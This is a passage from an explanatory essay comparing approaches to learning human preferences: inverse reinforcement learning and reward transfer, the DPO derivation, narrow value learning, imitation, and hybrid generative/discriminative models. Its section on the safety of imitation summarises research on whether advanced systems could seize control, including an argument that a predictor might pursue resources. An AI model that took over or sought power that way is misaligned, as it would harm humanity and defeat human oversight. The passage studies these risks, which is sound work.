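| 11 p.m. | 10/1 = 10 | 30/9 ≈ 3.3 | Watch the episode |

A viewer sets a bedtime reminder at 6 p.m. but later stays up to watch an episode. If the designer of the recommendation system assumes that people choose roughly optimally, they will infer from the viewing record that the viewer prefers the episode to sleep. If the designer's model of people includes discounting of future rewards, the reminder becomes evidence that the viewer would rather sleep. Neither inference settles which the viewer "really" wants, so a designer who sides with the 6 p.m. plan is making a value judgement, however reasonable.

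### The inference step by step

Evans and colleagues describe the basic method as inverting a model of decision-making. The designer starts with a prior, which is a probability for each account of what the person wants. The designer then specifies a likelihood, which is how probable each choice would be if that account were true and the person had certain limits. Bayes' rule combines the two:

P(values | choices) is proportional to P(values) × P(choices | values, limits).

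The result is the posterior, an updated probability for each account. The system then takes the action with the highest expected value under the posterior.

Take the user who chose between long correct answers and short wrong ones. Consider two hypotheses:

- **A:** The user wants brevity and picks the short answer with probability 0.8 throughout.
- **B:** The user wants correctness and picks the correct answer with probability 0.8 when able to check. When unable to check, the user falls back on brevity and picks the short answer with probability 0.8.

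The probability of the 20 choices under each hypothesis is the product of these terms:

| Choices | Under A | Under B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions: 8 long correct | 0.2^8 | 0.8^8 |
| Easy questions: 2 short wrong | 0.8^2 | 0.2^2 |
| Hard questions: 8 short wrong | 0.8^8 | 0.8^8 |
| Hard questions: 2 long correct | 0.2^2 | 0.2^2 |

The hard questions do not help decide between A and B, because both give the same probabilities there. On the easy questions, each of the eight correct picks favours B by 4 to 1, and each of the two wrong picks favours A by the same ratio. Overall, the data favour B by 4^6 to 1, or 4,096 to 1.

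If the designer thought A and B equally likely beforehand, the posterior probability of B is 99.98%. If the designer thought A a hundred times as likely as B, it is still about 98%. The strength of the evidence depends on the assumed reliability of 0.8. With a reliability of 0.7, the likelihood ratio falls to about 161 to 1, and with 0.9 it rises to about 531,000 to 1, but B remains more probable.

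Now the user gets the tool for checking hard questions. Hypothesis A predicts that the user will still pick the short wrong answer 80% of the time. Hypothesis B predicts that the user will now pick the long correct answer 80% of the time. B is almost certain under the posterior, so the full model predicts this switch too, and the assistant should give the long correct answer to the next hard question. Under B, it should have done so even before the tool arrived, although the user had picked the short wrong answer to eight of the ten hard questions. A policy fitted to those picks would give the short answer.

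### Carrying a reward to a new environment

The checking tool changes what the user can find out. Most theorems about transfer instead concern changes in the dynamics of the environment, meaning how likely each action is to lead to each next situation. For example, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) ask in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* whether a reward learned from one car in one city could train a different car in another city.

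This can fail even if drivers want exactly the same things in both cities, because many rewards fit the same demonstrations. Attach any number V to each situation and replace the true reward r with

r′ = r + V(now) − γ × (average V of the next situation),

where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Over a whole journey, the added terms cancel except for V at the starting point, which no action can change. So r and r′ call for the same behaviour, and demonstrations cannot tell them apart. But the average in the formula depends on the dynamics. In a new environment the terms no longer fully cancel, and each step leaves behind an error of

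γ × (average V of the next situation under the new dynamics − the same average under the old dynamics).

The error is small if the two environments are similar, but otherwise optimising the learned reward may produce the wrong behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for a wide class of models of how people behave, data from one environment are too ambiguous to guarantee the right optimal policy in another whose dynamics differ at all.

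*On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls a reward "disentangled" if it has the same optimal policy as the true one under every set of dynamics being considered. A designer can try to get such a reward by assuming it depends only on the situation, not the action, or by watching experts in more than one environment. A second environment with different dynamics helps because V has to cancel under both, which leaves far fewer choices of V.

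Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour work out how different the two environments have to be. They assume that both experts share one reward and behave almost optimally, with better actions more likely but no action ruled out. If the experts fall short of optimal by at most δ under the learned reward, then a system that optimises this reward in any new environment loses at most

δ / (c × sin²(θ/2))

by the standard of the true reward. Here c is a constant that depends on the problem, and θ is an angle that measures how much the two training environments differ. When θ is small, halving it makes the bound about four times as large.

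They give an example with two states, where the expert wants to be in the second. In both training environments the next state is almost entirely random, so the expert's actions reveal almost nothing about what it wants. A reward that penalises being in the second state fits the expert's behaviour nearly as well as the true one. In a third environment where actions do control the state, a system with that reward would leave the second state whenever it could. According to earlier theorems, two such environments were enough, but those theorems assumed perfect knowledge of the experts' policies, which no finite set of demonstrations provides.

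The guarantee is also very weak in practice. For the most common model of a slightly random expert, the bound includes a factor of e^(2R/((1 − γ)τ)), where R is the largest possible reward and τ measures how random the expert is. If γ is 0.9 and R equals τ, this factor alone is e^20, or about 485 million. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note that their conditions are sufficient in the worst case and may be stricter than necessary. They also ran a test in a grid world with two experts, one under a north wind and the other under an east wind, using between 1,000 and a million demonstrations from each. Stronger training winds made the two environments more different, and the learned reward then worked better under a south wind, as the theorem predicts.

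With only one training environment, they can guarantee transfer only to similar environments. Part of the bound depends on how much the new dynamics differ from the old, and more demonstrations do not reduce that part. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for any number of training environments. In its setting, the designer chooses where to watch the expert next, and the loss in a new environment has two parts. One shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of demonstrations. The other is a bias from anything that matters in the new environment but does not appear in any training environment.

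They tested this in randomly generated environments with 20 states and five actions. They trained each method on 100 demonstrations and then evaluated it in 1,000 unseen environments. The table gives the worst loss, multiplied by 100, for two sets of ten training environments. The environments in the evenly varied set all differed from each other to a similar degree, while some in the unevenly varied set were much more alike than others.

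| What the system learned from | Evenly varied set | Unevenly varied set |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavioural cloning, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Reward, each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward, most informative environments | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Robust imitation, several environments | 4.91 | 24.47 |

A reward learned in a single environment did worse than plain cloning, contrary to what Ng and Russell's phrase suggests. In the evenly varied set, most of the improvement came from seeing several environments, and imitation benefited almost as much as reward learning. Reward learning had a large advantage only in the unevenly varied set, and only when the designer could choose where to watch the expert. The test also favoured reward learning, because the simulated expert followed exactly the choice rule the method assumed and the system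 could plan afresh for each new environment.

Some of the most informative environments were ones where the expert failed. In a separate test with mazes, the method often picked mazes with no route to any goal. An expert who wanders at random in such a maze reveals that none of the reachable squares is worth more than another. When it chose mazes this way, the method needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as it did with 100 when it took the mazes in turn.

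Other guarantees depend on how well the demonstrations cover the situations that matter later. *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (Zhao, Wang and Bai, 2023) compares how often a good policy in the new environment would take each action in each situation with how often the old data include it. If the largest ratio is C, the number of demonstrations required grows in proportion to C. So if a rare junction on the old roads is 50 times as common on the new ones, the designer may need 50 times as much data, and if the old data never include it, there is no guarantee. The theorem shows that the system can accurately estimate any particular reward from the set that fits the expert, but the designer still has to decide which one is right.

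Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, close this gap with an assumption. The designer fixes the average reward of some reference behaviour in every situation, for instance by declaring that doing nothing is always worth zero. Only one reward then fits the expert's behaviour, so it can be transferred from a single environment, given enough coverage. They also show that estimating the reward and the new policy together works better than estimating one after the other, because errors in the reward then affect the policy less. But if doing nothing is harmless in one situation and dangerous in another, the designer has fixed the wrong reward, and better estimation will not correct the error.

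### What the case assumes

All of these guarantees assume a stable set of wants to infer. The expert in the new environment must have the same reward as the expert in the old one. This is plausible for a driver who changes cities, but less so for someone whose tastes develop through using the system, or for the viewer whose ranking of sleep and television reverses between 6 p.m. and 11 p.m.

The likelihood also has to be roughly right. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) points out that researchers who make different assumptions about the expert infer different rewards from the same behaviour. Suppose a person picks option X over option Y 80% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, X scores higher by ln 4, or about 1.39. If the designer assumes the person responds twice as strongly to differences in score, the gap is 0.69. If the designer assumes the person always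 chooses optimally, the two options must be equally good, because an optimal chooser would never pick the worse one.

Modelling what people want can still work when the likelihood is slightly wrong. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, as well as Villin and colleagues, extend their theorems to experts who do not quite follow the assumed rule, with an extra error that depends on how far the experts fall short of optimal. These results are more reassuring for a skilled driver with an occasional lapse than for a user who picks the wrong answer to 80% of hard questions.

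The designer also needs a good model of the environment. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli, 2023) shows that a small error in the estimated dynamics normally causes only a small change in the set of rewards that fit an expert's behaviour. It also gives an example in which the reward is allowed to depend only on the situation, and an arbitrarily small error in the dynamics shifts the set by a fixed amount. This restriction is a common way to make a reward transferable, but it can also make the inference more fragile.

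In the running example, the ratio of 4,096 to 1 measures only how much better B fits than A, so it does not rule out a user who simply likes short answers to hard questions. Mindermann and Armstrong argue in *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a general preference for simple explanations is not enough to resolve this kind of ambiguity. The designer has to add some knowledge of people from outside the data.

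## The case for fitting preferences directly

A full human model depends on assumptions about people that researchers cannot test with choice data. Those who favour direct fitting try to make as few of these assumptions as possible. They argue that if the aim is good behaviour, the designer can adjust the behaviour itself until it fits people's choices. This is in line with Vapnik's advice not to solve a more general problem as an intermediate step. For language models, the argument starts from a derivation showing that DPO and two-stage RLHF have the same optimal policy.

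### Deriving DPO

Rafailov and colleagues begin with the objective that two-stage RLHF already uses. For each prompt x, the policy π should maximise the average, over its own responses y, of

r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ).

The average of the log term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference policy, so this is the reward minus the usual penalty. RLHF approaches the maximum by trial and error, but a short calculation gives it exactly. Define a policy

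π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) over all possible responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logs and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log( π\*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

Now put this expression for r into the objective. The reference policy cancels, leaving

β log Z(x) − β × (KL divergence of π from π\*).

The first term does not depend on π. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π\*. This policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then rescales.

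This formula is not much use for getting from a reward to a policy, because Z(x) adds up every possible response and there are far too many. Rafailov and colleagues use it in the other direction, to write the reward in terms of the policy. The Bradley–Terry rule needs only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. The term β log Z(x) is the same for both responses, so it drops out. If y_w is the response the person preferred and y_l the one they rejected, then

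P(y_w preferred) = σ( β log( π\*(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π\*(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) ).

The reward has disappeared from the formula. The designer puts the policy being trained, π, in place of π\* and makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. That means minimising the average, over all comparisons, of

−log σ( β log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) ),

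which is the DPO loss.

Rafailov and colleagues also prove that the substitution does not restrict which Bradley–Terry preferences the method can represent. Two rewards that differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt predict the same choices and have the same best policy. Each family of such rewards has one member of the form β log(π/π_ref), and DPO fits that one.

### One comparison in numbers

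Suppose that β = 1 and that the chatbot has only three possible replies to the student with the late assignment.

| Reply | Reference policy | Reward | Reference × e^reward | Best policy | log(best/reference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite | 20% | 2 | 1.478 | 52.9% | 0.97 |
| Blunt | 30% | 1 | 0.815 | 29.2% | −0.03 |
| Rude | 50% | 0 | 0.500 | 17.9% | −1.03 |

The fourth column adds up to Z = 2.793, and dividing each of its entries by Z gives the best policy. The last column is the reward minus log Z, where log Z is about 1.03. The polite reply still scores 1 more than the blunt one, so both sets of scores predict that the person will prefer it 73% of the time.

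In practice the designer has only the comparisons, not the rewards. Training starts with the policy equal to the reference, so both log ratios are 0, the predicted probability is 50% and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. Suppose the person prefers the polite reply to the blunt one, and training moves the policy to 40% polite, 20% blunt and 40% rude. The polite reply is now twice as probable as under the reference policy, and the blunt one two-thirds as probable. The difference between the log ratios is log 3, or about 1.10, so the prediction rises to 75% and the loss falls to 0.288.

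Each update has a weight of β times the probability that the policy currently gives to the wrong choice. Here that probability falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Comparisons that the policy already predicts well therefore have less influence. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weight could make a language model degenerate.

The result depends heavily on β. With β = 0.1, the same change in the policy would raise the prediction only to 53%. To reach 75%, the odds of polite against blunt would have to grow by a factor of 3^10, or 59,049, instead of 3. A small β only weakly penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference, so the policy can move a long way.

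DPO also fits changes relative to the reference policy. If the reference policy gave the blunt reply 90 times as often as the polite one, a reward difference of 1 would only bring that down to 33 times. A policy can evidently fit a comparison perfectly and still usually give the reply the person rejected, and the best policy under two-stage RLHF has the same flaw. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) argues that the two methods pursue the same objective only when RLHF's best policy respects people's preferences. The derivation above does not need this condition, because the cancellation works whichever reply is more probable.

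DPO's appeal is mainly practical. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes it as much simpler to implement and more stable to train. In one of Rafailov and colleagues' tests, a language model had to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and an automatic classifier supplied the true reward. DPO achieved higher reward than PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, at every distance from the reference policy, even when PPO used the true reward. In that case PPO did not depend on a learned estimate of preferences, so its shortfall must have come from the optimisation. The models were small by current standards, and later comparisons have been less favourable to DPO.

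### The information argument

A reward model cannot contain more information about a person's preferences than the data used to fit it. This follows from the data processing inequality, a basic result in information theory. If the reward model depends on what the person wants only through the comparisons, then

information(wants; reward model) ≤ information(wants; comparisons).

The user who made 20 choices between long correct answers and short wrong ones provided at most 20 bits of information, because each choice has two possible outcomes and so carries at most one bit. The designer could fit a reward model to those choices and use it to label a million new pairs of answers, but the labels would still carry at most 20 bits about this user. The same limit applies to the policy trained on those labels, and the training can lose some of that information.

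This argument is correct, but a reward model could still help in two ways. First, it might make the information in the comparisons easier to use, just as a completed Sudoku grid is more useful than the clues to someone who wants to know what goes in a particular square, even though the clues already determine the answer. Second, the inequality assumes that no other information enters along the way. If the designer trains the reward model on additional comparisons, or builds in knowledge of how people make mistakes, the model can predict what the user wants better than the 20 choices alone would allow. The hypotheses about brevity and correctness were information the designer added, and they are only as good as the designer's understanding of people.

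### When both routes reach the same policy

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that under certain assumptions the reward model makes no difference at all. Every policy implies a reward for each response, namely the log of the probability that it gives the response. Their theorem assumes that:

- the reward models available to the designer express exactly the rewards that the available policies imply;
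- both routes use the same comparisons and the Bradley–Terry rule;
- every optimisation is exact;
- there is no reference policy, and the reinforcement learning maximises average reward plus entropy, a measure of how varied the policy's responses are.

Two-stage RLHF and direct fitting then produce the same policy, no matter how few comparisons there are or how poorly they cover the possible responses.

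The reward model and the directly fitted policy minimise the same loss over the same set of functions, so they learn the same function. The reward model's score for a response is therefore the log of the probability that the fitted policy gives it. The best policy for the reinforcement learning stage gives each response a probability proportional to e^score, by the same calculation as in the derivation of DPO. Since e^(log of a probability) is the probability itself, reinforcement learning produces the fitted policy again. For instance, if the fitted policy gives three responses probabilities of 40%, 20% and 40%, their scores are −0.92, −1.61 and −0.92, and exponentiating those scores returns the original probabilities.

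A second version of the theorem includes a reference policy and shows that two-stage RLHF gives the same result as DPO. It requires the further assumption that the designer's policies include the best of all possible policies, both with the reference term in the loss and without it.

Swamy and colleagues prove something similar for demonstrations. A method called SPIN trains a model to prefer human-written answers to its own. For a simple variant of SPIN, the average update is the same as in ordinary supervised fine-tuning, because the terms involving the model's own answers average to zero.

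The first assumption is the most open to doubt. Engineers often build the reward model from the same network as the policy, replacing the last layer with one that produces a single score, so the two are closely related. However, a policy builds up its score word by word, while a reward model can score the response as a whole. Even if the two can express the same functions, training may find a good reward model more easily than a good policy. Nobody optimises a large network exactly, either. Two-stage training did better in Swamy and colleagues' own experiments, so at least one assumption must fail in practice. The theorem does establish that a reward model has no automatic advantage, so anyone who claims one has to say which failed assumption it comes from.

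The theorem also covers only a reward with a simple choice rule. It does not cover a full human model that treats some choices as mistakes, because such a model is not fitted to the choices in the same way.

### Narrow aims

The other part of the case is about how much a system needs to know about people. In *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, Paul Christiano, who also worked on the backflip experiment, distinguishes two aims. An ambitious system learns what a person wants in the very long run, well enough to keep pursuing it after the person dies. A narrow system learns the person's immediate goals, such as arranging an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or fixing a bug without introducing new ones.

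The ambitious aim requires answers to questions on which people are unsure or contradict themselves, such as how to weigh their own welfare against that of others. Christiano doubts that there is always a single fact about what a person wants in such cases, and says it is unclear how to solve the problem even with unlimited computing power. The narrow aim avoids most of these questions, since a tool such as a scheduling assistant does not need a theory of population ethics.

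Some researchers use "narrow value learning" more broadly, for any method that produces the behaviour people want within some domain, without expecting it to work elsewhere. This definition refers only to behaviour, so it includes behavioural cloning and learning from comparisons, whether or not the system represents anyone's values. It also includes most inverse reinforcement learning, since researchers have mainly used inferred rewards to imitate people in situations like those in the data. Narrowness is then a matter of degree, ranging from very narrow systems that learn which food someone likes to much broader ones that help them achieve their life goals. A system general enough to match human intelligence would probably have to infer people's preferences, even if its designer never gave it an explicit model of them.

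Many narrow goals are useful in the long term, which helps answer the worry that narrow systems will not be enough. Christiano accepts that a sufficiently capable machine could make much better long-term plans than people can, and that people will eventually want to use them. But people also want to stay in control of their AI systems, gain resources and understand their own values better. A narrow system could pursue these goals with great ingenuity and leave the hardest questions for people to settle later. It could also help people deliberate by correcting errors they would recognise as errors, or help them make and carry out more sophisticated plans one step at a time. The narrow aim is easier but still hard, because it requires a robust grasp of difficult concepts such as "meaningful control".

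### The safety of imitation

Imitation is the simplest narrow method, and a very common one. Christiano (2016), in *How common is imitation?*, points out that object recognition systems copy human labellers and translation systems copy human translators. Christiano's *Against mimicry* gives the safety argument for imitation before criticising it. A "copycat" system predicts what its user would do and does that, so it "never does anything you wouldn't do". It will not scheme to take over the world unless its user would. The designer gets this protection without listing the possible catastrophes or finding a reward that rules them out.

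*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) extends the argument to very advanced systems. No human has gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. A system that seized control and let everyone die would be a terrible imitation of a human, so training it to imitate better should make that outcome less likely.

Cohen and Hutter also answer six arguments to the contrary. In one, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that accurate prediction may require an internal process that decides what to pay attention to. That process would have accuracy as its goal, and the best way to achieve most goals is to take control of the world's resources first. Cohen and Hutter reply that the process's choices have only ever affected the computation that produces the prediction. In the simplest model that fits this history, the choices have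 no other effects, so a process that uses this model has no reason to plan for any. The reply is plausible, but it depends on the process favouring simple models. It also concerns systems trained only to imitate, whereas developers of leading chatbots add reinforcement learning.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that this addition matters a great deal. Suppose a trusted person would never take a certain action, but an imitator with limited data cannot rule it out and gives it a probability of 0.1%. A policy that always takes the action has a KL divergence of log 1,000, or about 6.9, from the imitator, but an infinite one from the person. If the action earns over 6.9β more reward than the imitator gets on average, this policy scores higher than plain imitation on the usual penalised objective. Cohen and colleagues prove, for an idealised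 imitator, that a policy can get nearly the maximum reward in an unprecedented situation while staying fairly close to the imitator. More training data improves the penalty's protection extremely slowly. A designer who stops at imitation avoids this problem, because the imitator is not optimised for reward.

An imitator can also ask for help when it is unsure. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) prove that events that would be unlikely with the demonstrator in charge have bounded probability under such an imitator, and that its requests for help soon become rarer. But the ideal version takes too much computation to run, so any real system would have to approximate it.

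The safety of imitation depends on who is being imitated. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that language models learn from text by all sorts of people, and that the right prompt can make a model imitate any of them, including people who deceive others or seek power. Such a system could also combine the knowledge of many people, work faster than any of them and run as many copies. We know much less about what a person would do with those abilities than about what people have done without them. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) makes the more careful claim that an agent which imitates aligned human behaviour well enough should be aligned too.

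Christiano's own objection is that a machine may be unable to copy a person exactly, and that the closest copy may be useless. Suppose a person stacks some blocks in three seconds 95% of the time and knocks them over 5% of the time. A robot needs ten seconds to stack them, but it can knock them over just as the person does. If it always knocks them over, it matches the person 5% of the time, and its KL divergence from the person is log 20, or about 3. If it always stacks them slowly, it never matches the person, and the divergence is infinite. By either measure, the robot imitates the person best by knocking the blocks over every time, although the person would obviously prefer that it stack them slowly.

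*Mimicry and meeting halfway*, also by Christiano, proposes that the person make the task easier to copy. The person always completes the task, but tries to do it as the machine would, while the machine tries to do it as the person would. A second AI system tries to tell them apart. In the block example, the person would learn to stack the blocks slowly. No one trains the machine to bring about results in the world, which should make a carefully engineered catastrophe much less likely. However, the machine learns only what both can do in the same way, so if the person can only walk and the machine can only crawl, the machine will not learn to move at all.

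### Going beyond the teacher

The most common objection to imitation is that the system can't outperform its teacher. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) calls this a frequent point of confusion, since the main objective of imitation is to replicate the expert. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* accepts that even a perfect imitator has this limit, and says that superhuman results usually come from performing human actions faster and more consistently. It concludes that imitation is unlikely to compete with other methods in the long term, though imitators might be useful as research assistants.

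This objection applies to learning from demonstrations, which direct fitting does not require. DPO, like two-stage RLHF, can learn from comparisons of behaviour that the judge could not perform, such as the backflip. Suppose the quality of a policy's answers follows a bell curve. The better of two random answers is then on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean. If a person always picks the better answer, and each round of retraining raises the policy's average to that of the winners, ten rounds with the same spread would raise the mean by 5.6 standard deviations. In practice people make mistakes and the spread tends to shrink, but the quality of the person's own answers does not limit the quality of the policy's.

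The limit is now what people can judge. In the running example, the user chose the short wrong answer in 8 of 10 comparisons on hard questions, and more comparisons of the same kind would not correct a policy fitted to them. The best defence of direct fitting here is that the designer can keep collecting data as conditions change. Once the user has the new tool, they might choose the long correct answer in 8 of 10 new comparisons on hard questions, and the designer can fit the policy to those without a theory of why the user's choices changed. But the designer has to record whether the user had the tool for each comparison. If the designer pools the old and new comparisons, each answer wins 10 times on hard questions, and the policy learns nothing about which one to give.

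## The case for combining the two

Researchers who combine the two approaches tune how much they model, relying more on the model when data are scarce and less when it fits badly. Statisticians worked out the clearest version of this idea for classifiers such as spam filters.

### A setting between two extremes

Let x be a message and y its label. A generative fit maximises log p(x, y), the log probability of messages and labels together. A discriminative fit maximises log p(y|x), the log probability of the labels given the messages. Bouchard and Triggs proposed maximising a weighted mixture, which Druck, Pal and colleagues (2007), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Hybrid Generative/Discriminative Methods*, write as

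λ log p(x, y) + (1 − λ) log p(y|x).

At λ = 1 this is purely generative, and at λ = 0 it is purely discriminative. Because log p(x, y) equals log p(y|x) + log p(x), the mixture simplifies to

log p(y|x) + λ log p(x).

The labels always count in full, and λ sets how much the fit also depends on describing the messages. The term weighted by λ needs no labels, so the designer can add any number of unlabelled messages to it.

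Even with λ at 0.5, a message's text can contribute far more to the objective than its label. If a message has 100 words and the model gives each a probability of 1 in 1,000, log p(x) is about −691, while the log probability of a label with a 50% chance is only −0.7. Druck and colleagues used a similar mixture and tried weighting the labels from a hundred to ten million times as heavily as the text.

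### Two sets of parameters

In *Discriminative models, not discriminative training* (2005), Minka objects that a given model has only one correct likelihood, and so only one correct way to train it. On this view, a designer who trains a generative model "discriminatively" is training a different model. That model has two sets of parameters of the same kind, θ, which predicts the label from the message, and θ′, which describes the messages.

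*Principled Hybrids of Generative and Discriminative Models* (Lasserre, Bishop and Minka, 2006) builds on this idea by using a prior about how close θ and θ′ are. If the prior forces them to be equal, the result is the original generative model. If it treats them as unrelated, the messages don't influence θ, and the result is the discriminative model. For a blend, the prior says that θ and θ′ are probably close, and a number σ controls how far apart they tend to be.

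Suppose, for example, that the labels favour a value of 2 for some parameter, while the messages favour 0 and carry nine times as much weight. The designer then minimises

(θ − 2)² + 9(θ′ − 0)² + (θ − θ′)²/σ².

When σ is close to 0, the two must agree, and θ is 0.2. When σ = 1, θ is about 1.05, and when σ is very large, θ is 2. If the designer adds an unlimited number of unlabelled messages, θ falls to 0 when σ is close to 0, but only to 1 when σ = 1. A looser tie between the two, meaning a larger σ, therefore limits how much harm a wrong description of the messages can do, however many messages there are.

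Bishop and Lasserre (2007), in *Generative or Discriminative? Getting the Best of Both Worlds*, point out that if the generative model is exactly right, loosening the tie can only make the fit worse, so any improvement must come from a mismatch between the model and the truth. The blend's main drawback is that it doubles the number of parameters.

### What the blends achieved

Bishop and Lasserre tested their blend on artificial data. They drew 200 points from each of two elongated clusters and labelled only two points in each. The generative fit used all 400 points, but its dividing line was at right angles to the correct one because the model wrongly assumed that the clusters were round. The discriminative fit used only the four labelled points, so it ignored the information in the others about the shape of the clusters. Blends of the two classified new points best. They got a similar result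 with photographs of eight kinds of object, where 40 of the 400 training images had labels.

In a broader comparison, Druck and colleagues tested two blends and five other methods on 12 text-classification problems, with 5 to 25 labelled examples per class and up to 5,000 unlabelled ones. One of the blends was the most accurate in nine of the 12. But they picked the settings that did best on the test data, so these results show what the methods could achieve with ideal tuning. The better blend averaged 66.1% accuracy, compared with 64.6% for a support vector machine, a standard discriminative classifier that used no unlabelled examples, and 60.9% for the blend's own discriminative counterpart.

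Liang, Bach and colleagues, in *Asymptotically Optimal Regularization in Smooth Parametric Models*, derive a formula for how strong the generative part should be when there are many examples. They give it a weight of λ/n, where n is now the number of examples, so its influence fades as data accumulate. The best λ is roughly the amount by which the generative part steadies the estimates, divided by the square of the error it introduces. They calculated it for a simple problem with five yes-or-no features, varying the share of examples that broke the independence assumption of naive Bayes. The best λ was infinite when the assumption always held, 310 when it failed for 5% of examples, and 230 when it failed for half of them.

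A λ of 310 gives the generative part 31% as much weight as the discriminative part when there are 1,000 examples, and about 0.3% as much when there are 100,000. Surprisingly, the blend helped more when half of the examples broke the assumption than when 5% did, because the steadying effect had grown too. A partly wrong model can evidently still be useful. But the formula for λ depends on the true distribution, so in practice the designer has to estimate λ.

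Other hybrids use each approach for a different part of the model. Raina, Shen and colleagues (2003), in *Classification with Hybrid Generative/Discriminative Models*, fit most of the parameters generatively and a few discriminatively. For instance, word counts can be modelled generatively, while the weight of a message's header relative to its body is fit discriminatively. The discriminative fit needs little data because it sets few parameters.

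Terner and colleagues do something similar for every feature. They calculate the evidence from each feature separately, as naive Bayes does, then use logistic regression to weight it. This can correct naive Bayes's double counting of words such as "wire" and "transfer". In simulations with 32 features, their method always made fewer errors than logistic regression, and it made fewer than naive Bayes once the training set was large enough.

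### Starting from a psychological model

A psychological theory can play the same part in predicting human choices as the generative model does in filtering spam. In *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019), Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues used a theory called BEAST, which predicts how people choose between two gambles. BEAST assumes that people compare the gambles' expected values but also have four biases, including assuming the worst outcome and trying to avoid immediate regret.

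Researchers first generated about 100,000 pairs of gambles and used BEAST, a theory of human choice, to predict what share of people would choose each gamble. They trained a neural network to reproduce these predictions, then continued training it on real choices, in steps small enough to preserve most of what it had learned from BEAST. The network therefore starts with the theory's predictions, but training on real choices can change any of them.

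Error here is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual share of people choosing a gamble, so an error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical miss of 10 percentage points. On data from a 2015 prediction contest, which had only 90 pairs of gambles, a neural network without BEAST had an error of 0.0739, a typical miss of 27 points. BEAST alone had an error of 0.0099, and the two combined had an error of 0.0053, a typical miss of about 7 points. The best earlier method, which also combined BEAST with machine learning, had an error of 0.0070.

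They then collected 242,879 choices on 13,006 pairs of gambles to see how long the theory would remain useful as data grew. They used 80% of the pairs for training and varied how much of that data the network received.

| Share of the training data used | Reduction in error from starting with BEAST |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.023 |
| 25% | 0.0009 |
| 50% | 0.0003 |
| 75% | 0.0002 |
| 100% | 0.00002 |

With 1% of the data, or about 100 pairs, starting the network from BEAST reduced the error from 0.039 to 0.016. With 4%, the error was 0.0138, slightly lower than the 0.0141 that a random forest, the best method other than a neural network, reached with all the data. With the full training set, the advantage almost disappeared, although the network that started from BEAST still trained faster. This is much like the two regimes that Ng and Jordan described, except that training can move the network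 away from the theory's assumptions once there is enough data.

The test somewhat favoured the theory, because Bourgin and colleagues drew the 13,006 pairs from the same pool of artificial problems that BEAST had labelled. The network had therefore already trained on BEAST's predictions for the test pairs.

The network also learns to predict what people choose, which is not always what they want. BEAST represents a gamble's expected value separately from the biases, so a designer could in principle use it to distinguish a person's aims from their mistakes. But the trained network combines everything into a single prediction. Bourgin and colleagues acknowledge that they give up some of the theory's interpretability. This is a serious loss for an assistant meant to correct for people's errors.

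### Good and bad theories

The benefit also depends on the theory. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) reports on a second contest, held in 2018, in which 20 teams submitted predictions. The winners, including several of Bourgin's co-authors, fed BEAST's predictions and the separate biases behind them into a machine learning method. The only entry without any psychological theory came 16th. But a purely psychological model came second, and its predictions were not significantly worse than the winner's. So the contest is clearer evidence for using psychology than for combining it with machine learning.

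After the contest, Plonsky and colleagues tested several theories, both alone and as an extra input to a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. The table shows the errors for gambles with known odds and no feedback. Prospect theory is the best-known psychological theory of risky choice, and the priority heuristic is a simple rule by which people compare gambles on one aspect at a time.

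| Theory | Theory alone | Theory with random forest |
|---|---|---|
| BEAST | 0.0100 | 0.0092 |
| Prospect theory, with random errors | 0.0198 | 0.0190 |
| Prospect theory, without random errors | 0.1406 | 0.0232 |
| Priority heuristic | 0.2378 | 0.0375 |

Adding machine learning improved the predictions of every theory and corrected much of the error in the worst ones. But combining it with a weak theory still did much worse than BEAST alone, apparently because 182 training problems were too few for the random forest to fully correct the theory's errors.

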